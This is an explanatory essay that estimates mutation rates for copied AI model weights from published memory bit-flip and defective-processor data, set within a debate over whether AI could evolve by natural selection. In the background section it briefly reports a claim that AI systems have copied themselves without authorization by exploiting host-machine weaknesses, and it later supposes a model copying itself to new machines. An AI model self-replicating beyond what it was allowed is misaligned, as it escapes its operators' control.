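# Estimating mutation rates for copied AI models from hardware error rates in data centers

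## What counts as a mutation in a copied AI model

A trained AI model is a file of numbers that can be copied onto many machines. Each copy normally matches the original exactly, but hardware errors occasionally change a number. A particle from space can alter a value in a memory chip, and a processor with a manufacturing defect can produce a wrong result without anyone noticing. If the changed value gets into a file that people then copy, every copy made from that file has it too. A biologist would call this kind of inherited change a mutation.

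The mutation rate can mostly be calculated from the hardware failure rates that data-center operators have published. The rate matters to a dispute about the long-run future of AI. Some people think AI systems could keep the same goals for an extremely long time, because digital storage allows redundant copies and error-correcting codes on a scale that animals cannot match. Others expect the copies to diverge, after which natural selection would favor the ones that spread best, regardless of what their makers wanted.

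### Why it matters whether copies vary

Selection needs variation, a way to retain it from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants do. Biologists call these the Lewontin conditions. Hendrycks (2023) applied them to AI agents in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*: agents differ in their algorithms, data and computing resources; developers adapt new versions from old ones; and agents that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace humans and other AIs.

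Developers, not faulty hardware, produce all the variation in that account, and they do so deliberately and in large amounts. Hardware errors matter in a narrower case, where every member of the population is a copy of one file and nobody is retraining anything. There they may be the only source of inherited variation, and selection can do little without variation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model. When inherited behaviors stay fixed, a population adapts only as its better-adapted members multiply, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if those members start out rare. If all the copies are identical, there are no better-adapted members to multiply.

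How close AI is to meeting the conditions for Darwinian evolution is disputed. *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Announcing the study, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warned that AI systems may soon meet all the criteria for genuine Darwinian evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagreed, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a scientific commentary. He argued that selection need not produce selfish or dangerous AIs, because the outcome depends on which traits are selected and who decides what gets copied. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that AI systems have already copied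 themselves without explicit prompting, and without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in host machines. They conceded that this behavior is not yet a product of evolution.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argued that the breeder and ecosystem categories will be hard to use for governance until someone turns them into measurable thresholds. A mutation rate is an obvious candidate for one of the measurements, and we can estimate it at least for hardware errors.

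### Bits, weights and state

Computers store everything as strings of bits, each of which is a 0 or a 1. The numbers in a model's file are its weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training consists of adjusting them. Suppose a weight takes up 8 bits and holds the whole number 65, which is 01000001 in binary. If the last bit flips, the weight becomes 64, which will hardly ever matter. If the second bit flips instead, the weight becomes 1, but this still counts as only one changed bit.

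The worked examples from here on use one hypothetical model with a trillion 8-bit weights, for a total of 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. The human genome, with about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, holds roughly 6 × 10⁹ bits, over a thousand times fewer.

The file normally sits in storage, on disks or flash drives, and this stored file is the master copy. To use the model, an operator loads the weights into memory, the fast chips that hold the data a machine is working on. The processors, each with many cores that can calculate independently, then read the weights and do the multiplications that produce an answer. A loaded model is a running copy, and one master copy can supply thousands.

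A running copy also has state, which is everything it accumulates beyond its weights: the conversation so far, cached intermediate results, and any notes it saves to a memory file. If a user mentions their name at the start of a chat and the model uses it ten minutes later, the name was in the state, and the weights did not change.

### Faults, errors and silent corruption

A soft error is a changed bit in hardware with no defect, so rewriting the correct value repairs it completely. In the 2003 elections in the Belgian municipality of Schaerbeek, a computer credited one candidate with 4,096 extra votes. That number is 2¹², the amount a count gains when its thirteenth binary digit flips from 0 to 1, and investigators concluded that a stray particle had flipped it.

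Permanent damage is different because one fault can cause many errors. A fault is the underlying defect or event, while an error is one wrong value that a machine reads because of it. For example, a memory cell stuck at 0 when it should hold a 1 is one fault. If a program reads the cell a million times, it gets a million errors, and an error log could show a million entries for one wrong bit in one weight. Counting each of those entries as a mutation would overstate the number of mutations by a factor of a million.

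A flipped bit does not always cause harm. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge list the possible outcomes. If no program reads the bit, the fault is benign. If the memory can detect and correct the change, there is no error. If it can detect the change but not correct it, the result is a "detected unrecoverable error". Without protection, the flip causes harm only if it affects the program's output. The result is then silent data corruption, a wrong result that no hardware or software check reports.

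The scheme in the slides needs amending for copied models because, under it, a flipped weight that no calculation uses is benign. Copying the model still reads that weight, so the change can pass into the next copy without ever having affected an answer.

Silent corruption can also begin in the processor, even when the memory works correctly. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) gives the schematic example of a processor that multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 5, then describes a real case from Facebook's data centers, where files had gone missing from a database. The software calculated each file's size before decompressing it. On one machine the result was sometimes zero, so the software treated the file as empty and skipped it. The machine's logs showed no errors, but engineers eventually traced the problem to core 59 of its processor. When calculating the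 whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, the core returned 0 every time instead of 156, although it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly.

*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) reports that some processor cores at Google computed wrong results without visibly failing, because of defects that manufacturing tests had missed. This contradicts engineers' general assumption that cores are "fail-stop", meaning that they either work or visibly stop working. Such defects do not always repeat as consistently as the one on core 59. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson) describes a series of baffling crashes in OpenAI's data infrastructure, some of which came from a single physical machine whose processor "just didn't do math correctly". Several weeks of stress tests failed to reproduce the fault, but those crashes stopped once the engineers took the machine out of service. They found the problem only because the wrong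 value was an address that the program needed to continue, whereas the same error in a model's weight would probably not have caused a crash.

### Body cells and the germ line

Most mutations in animals are not passed to offspring. A mutation in a skin cell may affect that cell and the cells that descend from it, but it is lost when the animal dies. Only a mutation in the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, can be inherited.

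A running copy is like the skin cell. If a bit flips in its memory, it works with a slightly different weight until the operator restarts it and reloads the weights from the master copy. A flip in the master copy is a germ-line mutation, since every running copy loaded afterwards will have it. The estimate therefore has to count inherited changes, those that pass to later copies, and most faults in a data center never cause one.

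In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that builds a duplicate of itself from a blueprint and then gives the duplicate a copy of the blueprint. Only changes to the blueprint are heritable. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains that random changes to the parts of the blueprint for building, copying and control leave a sterile machine, while changes to the part for an extra module, which has other functions, produce a working machine with a new heritable trait. Present-day models resemble the extra module, because the machinery that copies them (file systems, networks, loading software) lies outside the weights. A flipped weight therefore does not make a model sterile, and an operator will copy a slightly damaged file as readily as a sound one unless something checks it.

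The information that counts as the genes differs between systems. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes small networks that learn to classify images and to copy a string of 100 bits that encodes their own design. When a network miscopies the string, its offspring inherit the mistake. They don't inherit its weights, because each new network develops its own through training. When people copy a commercial model, however, they copy the weights, and nobody trains them again.

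Chain copying blurs the line between body and germ line. Each new copy is made from the previous copy instead of from one master, so an error in a running copy can become permanent. A model would be doing this if it copied itself to new machines from its own working memory rather than from the original file.

The other practice is passing state on to later copies. Lo and Zhao distinguish learning that affects only an individual's performance from Lamarckian evolution, in which descendants inherit the improvements an individual learned. State is normally lost with the individual, like the first kind of learning. It becomes heritable if later copies load the memory files of earlier ones, or if developers train the next version on what the current one wrote. Corrupted values could be inherited in the same way, but deliberate changes would surely outnumber them.

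### The formula

The expected number of inherited changes can be written in one line:

**U = (r × B × T × e + c) × k**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U | inherited changes per copy in one round of copying |
| r | raw bit flips per bit per day |
| B | number of bits in the model |
| T | days between reloads |
| e | fraction of flips that escape error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits to repair or reveal changes |
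| c | wrong values that faulty computation writes into the copy |
| k | fraction of changes that pass to the next copy |

The product r × B × T gives the raw number of flips that a copy collects before its next reload, and e removes those that the memory hardware repairs or reports. The term c stands outside that product because error-correcting memory protects a value only after a processor has written it. If a defective core writes 0 where it should have written 156, the memory will preserve the 0.

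Usually k matters most. It is zero if every new copy comes from an untouched master, however many bits flip in the running copies. It is 1 if each copy is made from the previous one without checks, and somewhere in between if a checksum (a short number computed from the data, which reveals most alterations) catches some of the altered files. The master copy needs a separate calculation that uses values of r and e for disks or flash drives and sets T to the time between checks of the file. Dividing U by B converts a rate per copy into a rate per bit, the form biologists often use to compare species.

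Hardware engineers rarely state r in flips per bit per day. Their unit is the FIT, short for "failures in time", and one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operating a device. Dixit and colleagues cite an estimate of 50,000 FIT for on-chip memory without error correction, which works out at one failure every 20,000 hours, or a little over two years. For memory chips the usual figure is FIT per megabit, and the conversion goes like this:

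1 FIT per megabit = 10⁻⁹ failures per hour ÷ 10⁶ bits = 10⁻¹⁵ per bit-hour

10⁻¹⁵ per bit-hour × 24 hours = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per bit-day

(A megabit in memory chips is strictly 1,048,576 bits, which lowers the result by about 5 percent. No estimate of this kind is accurate enough for that to matter.)

At 1 FIT per megabit, the example model would collect 8 × 10¹² × 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 0.19 flips a day, or about one every five days. Over a month without a reload, it would collect 5.8. With no error correction and no defective cores, U would be 5.8 if someone made the next copy straight from the running model and zero if they made it from the master. The rate of 1 FIT is just the unit here, and measured rates for real memory differ from it and from each other.

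U is an average, so it can mislead when errors come in clumps. A million running copies with a million changed bits between them have an average of one each. If the changes fall independently, about 63 percent of the copies have at least one. If they all come from a single machine with a bad memory chip, one copy is badly damaged and the other 999,999 are unchanged. The average is the same in both cases, but selection would have a great deal of variation to act on in the first and almost none in the second.

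## Choosing a bit-flip rate for memory

The published figures that could serve as r, the raw rate of bit flips, differ by a factor of roughly ten million. In unprotected memory, the example model would collect more than 13,000 flips a day at the highest rate and one in about twenty months at the lowest. Most of this difference comes from what the engineers measured. They tested chips from different decades, and some counted every wrong value that a machine read while others counted the underlying faults.

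### How a particle flips a bit

A computer's main memory is nearly always DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds each bit as a small electric charge in its own cell. A charged cell might stand for 1 and an empty one for 0. Anything that adds or drains enough charge will make the chip read the wrong value.

Alpha particles can flip bits in memory. They are clumps of two protons and two neutrons that uranium, thorium and some other radioactive elements give off as they decay. An alpha particle is electrically charged, so it knocks electrons loose along its path through the silicon. Nearby circuits collect the loose charge, and if it exceeds the charge in a cell, the bit flips. The radioactive atoms are often in the chip's own packaging. Rauch's *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits* lists ceramics and solder among the common sources. It also describes a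 Colorado plant that supplied ceramic for Intel's early memory chips and used water contaminated by tailings from a uranium mine. Manufacturers have since eliminated most sources of alpha particles from their materials, according to *Soft Errors in Electronic Memory* (2004), a review by the chip company Tezzaron.

Neutrons are harder to keep out, because effective shielding would take meters of concrete or rock. They come from cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space that hit the atmosphere and set off showers of secondary particles. At ground level, most of the secondary particles that threaten chips are neutrons. A neutron has no charge and usually passes straight through a chip, but occasionally it hits the nucleus of a silicon atom. The collision produces charged fragments, which disturb the circuit much as an alpha particle does.

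### Tests underground, on mountains and in particle beams

*Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories* (O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1992 IBM test that measured how many memory errors come from cosmic rays by moving chips to a place the rays couldn't reach. Engineers first ran 864 commercial chips of 4 megabits each for 4,671 hours on the second floor of a building in East Fishkill, New York, close to sea level, and recorded 24 errors. They then ran the chips for another 5,863 hours in a nearby vault under about 20 meters of rock. At the earlier rate they should have seen about 30 errors, but they saw none, so virtually all the errors in the first test must have come from cosmic rays. The rate above ground was 5,950 FIT per chip, or 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit-day.

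An earlier IBM experiment used altitude as well. The engineers chose a 288-kilobit chip that was unusually sensitive to radiation and ran it in Vermont at 100 meters above sea level, in Boulder at 1,600 meters, in Leadville at 3,100 meters, and under 200 meters of rock in Kansas. Polonium-210 had contaminated the chips, which complicated the comparison. It emits alpha particles and has a half-life of 138 days, so the error rate was falling throughout the experiment for reasons unrelated to cosmic rays. To separate the causes, O'Gorman and colleagues wrote the total rate as a sum:

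**rate = A × 2^(−t/138) + B + C**

Here t is the time in days, A is the initial contribution from polonium, B covers longer-lived alpha emitters and electrical noise, and C is the contribution from cosmic rays, which is zero underground. Two measurements in Vermont at different times and one in Kansas gave three equations for the three unknowns. With the alpha particles subtracted, the cosmic-ray rate in Leadville was more than ten times the rate in Vermont, and it rose in proportion to the number of neutrons. Some strikes in Leadville flipped up to five bits at once. More than 0.8 meters of concrete, plus 19 centimeters of iron and 18 of wood, only cut the cosmic-ray rate to a third, so ordinary buildings offer limited protection.

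Both kinds of experiment take months. A beam test is faster because an accelerator fires far more neutrons or protons at the chip than it would meet naturally. Engineers count the flips at each particle energy E and work out the chip's cross-section σ(E), which is the effective size of the target that it presents to such particles. They then multiply by the natural flow of particles f(E) and add up over all energies:

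**rate = ∫ σ(E) f(E) dE**

Beam tests predicted 7,330 FIT for the 4-megabit chip, and IBM measured 5,950 at East Fishkill. The predicted and measured rates agreed to within about 30 percent for all the chips that O'Gorman and colleagues tested on the ground. Beam tests therefore predict errors from particle strikes well, but they don't measure errors from wear or manufacturing defects.

### One error per 256 megabytes per month

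The most familiar figure for memory errors is one error per 256 megabytes per month. Since 256 megabytes is about 2.1 × 10⁹ bits, the rate is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. People have used this figure in many kinds of arguments, including a forecast of AI's very long-run future.

The figure is thinly sourced. Scientific American gave it in an article on solar superstorms, crediting IBM's 1990s studies of background radiation, and Wikipedia repeated it. Harrison (2010) asked on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow how likely a cosmic ray was to affect a program. The leading answer quoted Wikipedia, and another contributor pointed out that the magazine article gave no further reference.

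Tezzaron's review cites two sources for the same figure, an EE Times news story from June 1998, "IBM moves to protect DRAM from cosmic invaders", and a paper by the memory designer MoSys. The figure can be traced no further than the trade press. It does not appear in the review by O'Gorman and colleagues, but their 4-megabit chips would have produced about two errors per 256 megabytes per month, so it is a reasonable figure for some chips of that period.

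Other chips of the same period had far lower error rates. *Cosmic ray soft error rates of 16-Mb DRAM memory chips* (Ziegler, Nelson and colleagues, 1998) reports measurements of 26 different chips from nine vendors, covering three ways of storing charge. A plot of 21 such chips in SRIM's *Trends in Electronic Reliability* shows that the worst had over a thousand times the error rate of the best. Chips that stored charge in the silicon around a trench were very sensitive to cosmic rays, while those that stored it inside the trench were hardly affected.

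Tezzaron left the results from Ziegler and colleagues out of its table because they were "anomalously low", and concluded that 1,000 to 5,000 FIT per megabit was reasonable for modern memory. The low results turned out to be a better indication of later error rates. Tezzaron's own table also included a low estimate, from the manufacturer Micron, of two to four errors per 256 megabytes per year.

### Counting errors in working machines

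In *A Memory Soft Error Measurement on Production Systems*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2007) looked for soft errors in 212 servers in use at the search engine Ask.com. They monitored the servers for about three months, with the hardware set to log the errors it detected. The servers logged 8,288 errors, all on 11 machines. On nine of these, errors recurred at the same addresses, which points to permanent damage. The other two had one suspected soft error each.

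After excluding the nine damaged machines, Li and colleagues observed two errors in 73,571 gigabyte-days of memory, a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per bit-day. Because a count of two could easily be due to chance, they also calculated an upper bound of 0.56 FIT per megabit, or 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per bit-day. If the true rate were higher than that, there would be less than a 1 percent chance of seeing so few errors. Even this bound is about a thousand times lower than the 256-megabyte figure.

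A study published two years later seemed to contradict this result. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, analyzed data from most of Google's servers between January 2006 and June 2008. These servers used DDR1 and DDR2, successive generations of the same memory standard, and a related type of memory. The average error rate was 25,000 to 70,000 FIT per megabit, at least 45,000 times the bound from Ask.com. Over 8 percent of memory modules, the small circuit boards that carry the chips, had at least one error in a year.

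This count included every error that the hardware corrected, even repeated errors from the same cell, and the monitoring software could not reliably distinguish soft errors from permanent damage. Schroeder and colleagues nevertheless concluded that permanent defects probably caused most of the errors. A module with one error was 13 to 228 times more likely than an error-free module to have another in the same month, whereas particles strike at random, so one strike should not make another more likely. Busy machines also had more errors than idle ones at the same temperature, as one would expect if programs kept reading the same bad cells.

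Sorting the errors into faults takes more detailed logs. Sridharan and Liberty (2012), in *A Study of DRAM Failures in the Field*, used such logs from Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with about 2.7 million memory chips. They counted all the errors from each chip over 11 months as a single fault, since two independent faults in one chip would be very rare. They found a rate of 0.066 FIT per megabit, or 66 FIT per chip, which is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ faults per bit-day.

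The data from Jaguar also put an upper limit on the share of faults that were transient, a category that includes soft errors. Jaguar's hardware read through the whole memory every few hours and rewrote any value it had corrected, a process called scrubbing. A soft error should disappear after one such pass, so a chip that produced errors over more than one pass almost certainly had a lasting defect. Only 28.8 percent of the faulty chips had errors confined to a single pass. Transient faults made up at most that share, because some of those chips may have had lasting defects that didn't show up again.

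Meza (2018), in *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures*, examined 14 months of errors across all of Facebook's servers, which used DDR3. About 9.6 percent of the servers had a corrected error over a year. Among servers with errors, the mean was 497 a month but the median was 9, and the worst 1 percent of them produced 97.8 percent of all the errors. The largest error counts came from failures in the processor's memory circuitry or in the connection between processor and memory, which together accounted for 85 percent of errors, so the memory cells were probably fine in many of the worst cases. Each of these two problems affected little more than 1 percent of the servers with errors in a given month. Isolated errors that did not repeat, the kind a particle would cause, occurred on 56 percent of those servers but made up only 7.8 percent of the errors.

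The figures for DDR4 come from Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in a corrigendum to their paper *A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field*. They count faults, as Sridharan and Liberty did, and report 72 FIT per chip for one vendor and 96 for the other. The breakdown of faults should be taken from the corrigendum, not the original 2023 paper, because a bug in the earlier analysis made some errors in one column of a chip look like errors in two, so some single-bit faults appeared to affect two bits. After the correction, about 77 percent of faults affect a single bit. Transient faults probably make up 39 percent of the total for the first vendor and 28 percent for the second.

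Beigi and colleagues give these rates per chip, so the rate per bit depends on each chip's capacity. If the chips hold 8 gigabits, a common size for DDR4, the rates are 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ faults per bit-day. They would be half as high for 16-gigabit chips and twice as high for 4-gigabit chips, but this uncertainty is small compared with the others here.

### Do cosmic rays still cause many of the errors?

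IBM's underground test showed that cosmic rays caused nearly all the soft errors in one type of chip in 1992, but they may not cause many of the errors in a modern data center. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues, 2024) compared the error logs of two computers in Barcelona with readings from a neutron detector in Guadalajara, Spain. One computer was the supercomputer MareNostrum 3, which logged 4.5 million corrected errors in about two years. The other was Mont-Blanc, an experimental machine with mobile-phone memory and no hardware error correction.

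The researchers found no sign that cosmic rays influenced memory errors. After they adjusted for the huge number of comparisons, none of the tests on MareNostrum's transient errors showed a meaningful correlation with neutron counts. For corrected errors in general, 40 tests did, but 36 of those involved just three modules where the same few cells had failed up to thousands of times, which cosmic rays are unlikely to explain. Neutron readings also didn't help a machine-learning model predict errors, since it did just as well when the researchers shuffled the readings.

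They also rechecked another team's earlier claim about Mont-Blanc. That team had noticed that errors affecting several bits peaked around midday, and suggested cosmic rays as the main cause. However, the detector recorded no daily cycle in neutrons, so the position of the Sun could not explain the peak through changes in neutron levels.

There are two standard objections to a negative result like this. The first is that error correction hides the particle strikes. After finding no link between neutrons and uncorrected errors at Los Alamos, El-Sayed and Schroeder suggested that the hardware had perhaps repaired nearly all the damage from particles. This objection is weaker against the Barcelona study, which included corrected errors and a machine without error correction. The second objection is that the Barcelona site is too low. Both machines stood only 100 meters above sea level, and Boixaderas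 and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis at higher sites. An earlier comparison did find higher error rates at Los Alamos, at 7,320 feet, than at Oak Ridge, at 850 feet, but it found them in SRAM, the faster memory inside processors, not in DRAM.

I think a bigger weakness is that the neutron counts varied so little. The most common readings were between 70 and 72 per second, a spread of about 3 percent. Even if neutrons caused every transient error, the resulting changes in the error rate would be hard to detect amid the noise. IBM's experiments compared places where the number of neutrons differed by a factor of ten or more. The Barcelona results are therefore good evidence that cosmic rays do not cause most logged errors, but weak evidence that they no longer flip bits at all.

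### Newer memory and AI chips

The weights of a large running model are usually in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor. Few public measurements exist for this type of memory. Boixaderas and colleagues counted only three studies in the last couple of decades with beam-test results for DRAM or HBM. One of them, by Sullivan and colleagues in 2021, covered the memory of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models.

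DDR4's bit-flip rate is the best available stand-in for HBM's, but it needs a wide margin. HBM differs from ordinary server memory in layout, temperature and workload, and bit-flip rates varied a thousandfold among 16-megabit chips in the 1990s, which shows how much design can matter. A hundredfold margin in either direction seems prudent to me, although no measurement supports that exact number.

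DDR5 chips can correct a single wrong bit internally, a feature that Beigi and colleagues link to the rise in single-bit faults as cells shrink. The chips may not report these corrections to the rest of the computer, so a count from DDR5 server logs would already exclude many of the flips. Using that count as r in the formula and then multiplying by e would remove the same corrections twice. The corrigendum contains some DDR5 figures, but they appear to be estimates of how DDR5's error correction would handle the faults seen in DDR4, not counts from DDR5 servers.

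### The rates side by side

The table puts the figures into the same units, but the rows that count errors are not directly comparable with those that count faults.

| Source | Memory | What the figure counts | FIT per megabit | Per bit-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-megabyte figure, as listed by Tezzaron | 1990s chips | soft errors | 670 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| O'Gorman and colleagues | 4-megabit chips, 1992 | soft errors near sea level | 1,500 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
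| Li and colleagues | Ask.com servers | soft errors, upper bound | 0.56 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Google servers, 2006–08 | corrected errors | 25,000–70,000 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Sridharan and Liberty | Jaguar, DDR2, 2009–10 | logged errors | 120 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Sridharan and Liberty | the same | faults | 0.066 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Boixaderas and colleagues | MareNostrum 3, DDR3, 2014–16 | corrected errors | 280 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹² |
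| Beigi and colleagues | DDR4, assuming 8-gigabit chips | faults | 0.009–0.012 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Beigi and colleagues | the same | faults, likely transient only | 0.003 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

I left out Facebook's servers because Meza gives no rate per bit, and Mont-Blanc because its published totals are inconsistent. The Mont-Blanc monitoring program ran for 4.2 million node-hours and checked about 3 gigabytes on each node, which should come to about 13 billion megabyte-hours, but Boixaderas and colleagues give 135 million.

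### Why the figures differ so much

The largest part of the gap comes from counting errors instead of faults. A single machine, Jaguar, logged just under 250,000 errors a month, but at the measured fault rate it developed only about 130 new faults a month, or one for roughly every 1,900 logged errors. The true number of errors per fault was probably higher, since the logging software missed some errors when many arrived together.

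A similar correction brings Google's figure into line. Suppose that each of the 8 percent of modules with errors had one fault, and that a typical module held 2 gigabytes, the middle of the three sizes in the fleet. Then the fault rate is

0.08 ÷ (365 days × 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per bit-day.

This rate is about 50,000 to 130,000 times lower than the error rate from the same servers and happens to equal the upper bound from Ask.com. The calculation is crude, but it removes about five of the seven orders of magnitude.

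A few bad modules make the averages even more misleading. Most of the Google modules had no errors. Among those that did, the mean was between 20,000 and 140,000 errors a year, depending on the type of machine, while the median was between 42 and 167. The worst fifth produced over 94 percent of the errors, so hardly any module had an error count near the average.

The chips' ages account for most of the rest of the gap. IBM's sensitive 288-kilobit chip from the 1980s had about 8 × 10⁻⁹ flips per bit-day near sea level. The 4-megabit chip of 1992 had less than a hundredth of that, and the rate of likely transient faults in DDR4 is about 400,000 times lower still. Li and colleagues judged that smaller cells had reduced errors overall, because they are hit less often and collect less of the charge that a particle releases. Engineers had feared that errors would increase, because a smaller cell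 also holds less charge and so takes less to upset. Li and colleagues also noted that the modules in the Ask.com servers stood upright, which exposed less area to particles from above.

Faults per chip have changed much less than faults per bit. Jaguar's 1-gigabit chips had 66 FIT each, and the DDR4 chips had 72 and 96. If the DDR4 chips held eight times as much, most of the improvement per bit came from fitting more bits onto a chip that fails about as often as before. Meza's results from Facebook fit this pattern only loosely. Servers with 2-gigabit chips failed 2.4 times as often as those with 1-gigabit chips, so the rate per cell rose. Going from 2 to 4 gigabits multiplied the failure rate by only 1.8, so the rate per cell fell slightly.

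The table's bit-day rates for faults ignore the fact that one fault can change more than one bit. About half of Jaguar's faults and 23 percent of those in DDR4 affected multiple bits, sometimes across a whole row or bank of the chip. Beigi and colleagues put faults that affect an entire chip at 0.4 and 0.7 FIT for the two vendors. If such a fault scrambled all the data in the chip, about half the bits would be wrong by chance, and these rare events alone would average 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 9 × 10⁻⁹ wrong bits per bit-day, which is higher than any rate in the table. But a million chips would have only about three to six such failures a year, each drastic enough that someone would probably notice. A fault rate is therefore best read as the number of separate events, most of which change one bit.

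### Which rate to use

I would estimate the number of separate changes that a running copy picks up in unprotected memory using the DDR4 fault rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ per bit-day, with 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ as a cautious high value. For the terabyte model, these rates give about one event every 20 months and one every ten days, respectively. The count should include both permanent and transient faults, because saving the running copy to a file would preserve the wrong value either way. However, reloading the weights does not fix a permanent fault, because a stuck cell will corrupt whatever weight the machine loads into it next.

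The transient rate, 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁷, is the better choice for questions about particles, such as what would happen if a data center moved to a mountain. IBM's results suggest multiplying the cosmic-ray part of this rate by ten or more at 3,100 meters. Permanent faults have other causes, so these results are not a reason to multiply their rate.

Error rates like Google's are useful for estimating how often a program would read a wrong value without error correction, or how often the hardware would have to correct errors, but they should not be used as r in the formula. To estimate how many copies have any error, it is simpler to use the share of servers affected in a year than the rate per bit. That share was about a tenth at Facebook and a third at Google.

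The 256-megabyte figure is still useful as a deliberately pessimistic assumption. An argument that hardware errors are too rare to matter should still hold at 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, where the terabyte model would collect about 120 flips a day before any correction. The rate to use when testing the claim that errors will inevitably erode a model's goals is 10⁻¹⁶.

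## Adding processor cores that compute wrong answers

The bit-flip rate r covers values that change while they sit in memory. The term c covers values that were already wrong when a processor wrote them. It depends on how many processors have defective cores and how often those cores make mistakes. It is harder to estimate than r because Meta, Google and Alibaba have published rough figures for the first but far less about the second.

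### How a core can be wrong only some of the time

A processor's clock ticks a few billion times a second. Between ticks, electrical signals pass through a chain of transistors, and at the next tick the processor stores whatever value has reached the end. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks*, silent errors usually come from weak transistors, which switch slowly, or from resistive opens, which are partly broken connections. Either fault slightly delays the signal. On a short chain the signal still arrives before the next tick, but on a long chain it can arrive too late, and the processor then stores a wrong value.

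The length of the carry chain depends partly on the numbers being added. In a simple adding circuit, adding 1 to 01111111 sends a carry through seven positions, while adding 1 to 00000000 produces no carry. A slow transistor in the carry circuit could therefore make the first sum wrong without ever affecting the second.

Voltage, clock speed and temperature also change how fast transistors switch. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a defective processor whose answer to 3 × 5 might be right or wrong depending on its voltage or which data center it is in. Processors can also begin to fail as they age. In one of the paper's experiments at Meta, engineers ran the same sequence of calculations on a device once a day, and the device began to fail only after six months.

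### Why factory tests miss these defects

A manufacturer tests millions of chips, so every extra second per chip reduces production. A complete test would be impossible anyway. An instruction that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, and checking them all at a billion multiplications a second would take about 10²² years. The tester would also have to repeat the checks at other temperatures, because some defects appear only in a cold chip and others only in a hot one.

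Many defective chips therefore reach customers. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of defective chips that pass manufacturing tests is at least ten times the industry's target for every type of computing chip in data centers. Semiconductor Engineering gives an estimate that about 80 percent of silent errors come from chips that were already defective when they left the factory.

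### Tracing the missing files to core 59

Finding a single defect can take a lot of work. Dixit and colleagues describe how engineers at Meta traced missing files to one faulty core.

The engineers first logged every step of the job on every machine involved and narrowed the problem down to one machine, which gave wrong results only occasionally. The program was running several threads, or parallel strands of work, on different cores. When the engineers limited it to a single thread, the errors no longer looked random. They occurred on core 59 and only for certain inputs. In three consecutive runs, the core returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁶⁸, which should be 652. It also returned 0 for 1.1⁵³, but it gave the correct 1,692 for 1.1⁷⁸.

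The engineers then had to find the faulty instruction. The program was written in Scala, whose code turns into processor instructions only as it runs, so they had no finished list to inspect. They used a profiling tool to print the 430,000 lines of instructions, then cut them down to 60 lines that still reproduced the error.

The engineers then saw that the core did not always return zero. It gave 32,809 for 1.1¹⁰⁷ instead of 26,854, and 1 for 1.1⁻³ when the whole-number part should have been 0. A wrong but nonzero file size could cut a file short instead of making it vanish. They used their short program to test other machines and found more with the same fault.

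### How many processors are defective

Dixit and colleagues reported that by 2021, Meta had tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data. In 2022, Dixit, Boyle and colleagues put the rate at about one device in a thousand.

Google discovered its defective cores after a harmless change to a low-level software library. The new version made heavier use of some rarely used instructions, and a data-analysis system began to give wrong answers. The errors always came from a small group of machines. The engineers call cores that develop this behavior "mercurial". They declined to publish exact rates for business reasons, but the blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes their figure of "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines".

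The most precise count comes from Alibaba. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of more than a million processors in 28 data centers over 32 months. Engineers ran 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer and found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, or about one in 2,800. The manufacturer confirmed each defect.

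| When Alibaba tested | Faulty processors per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| On delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| On delivery to the data center | 0.180 |
| When reinstalling a machine's system | 2.306 |
| Regular tests during service | 0.348 |
| Total | 3.61 |

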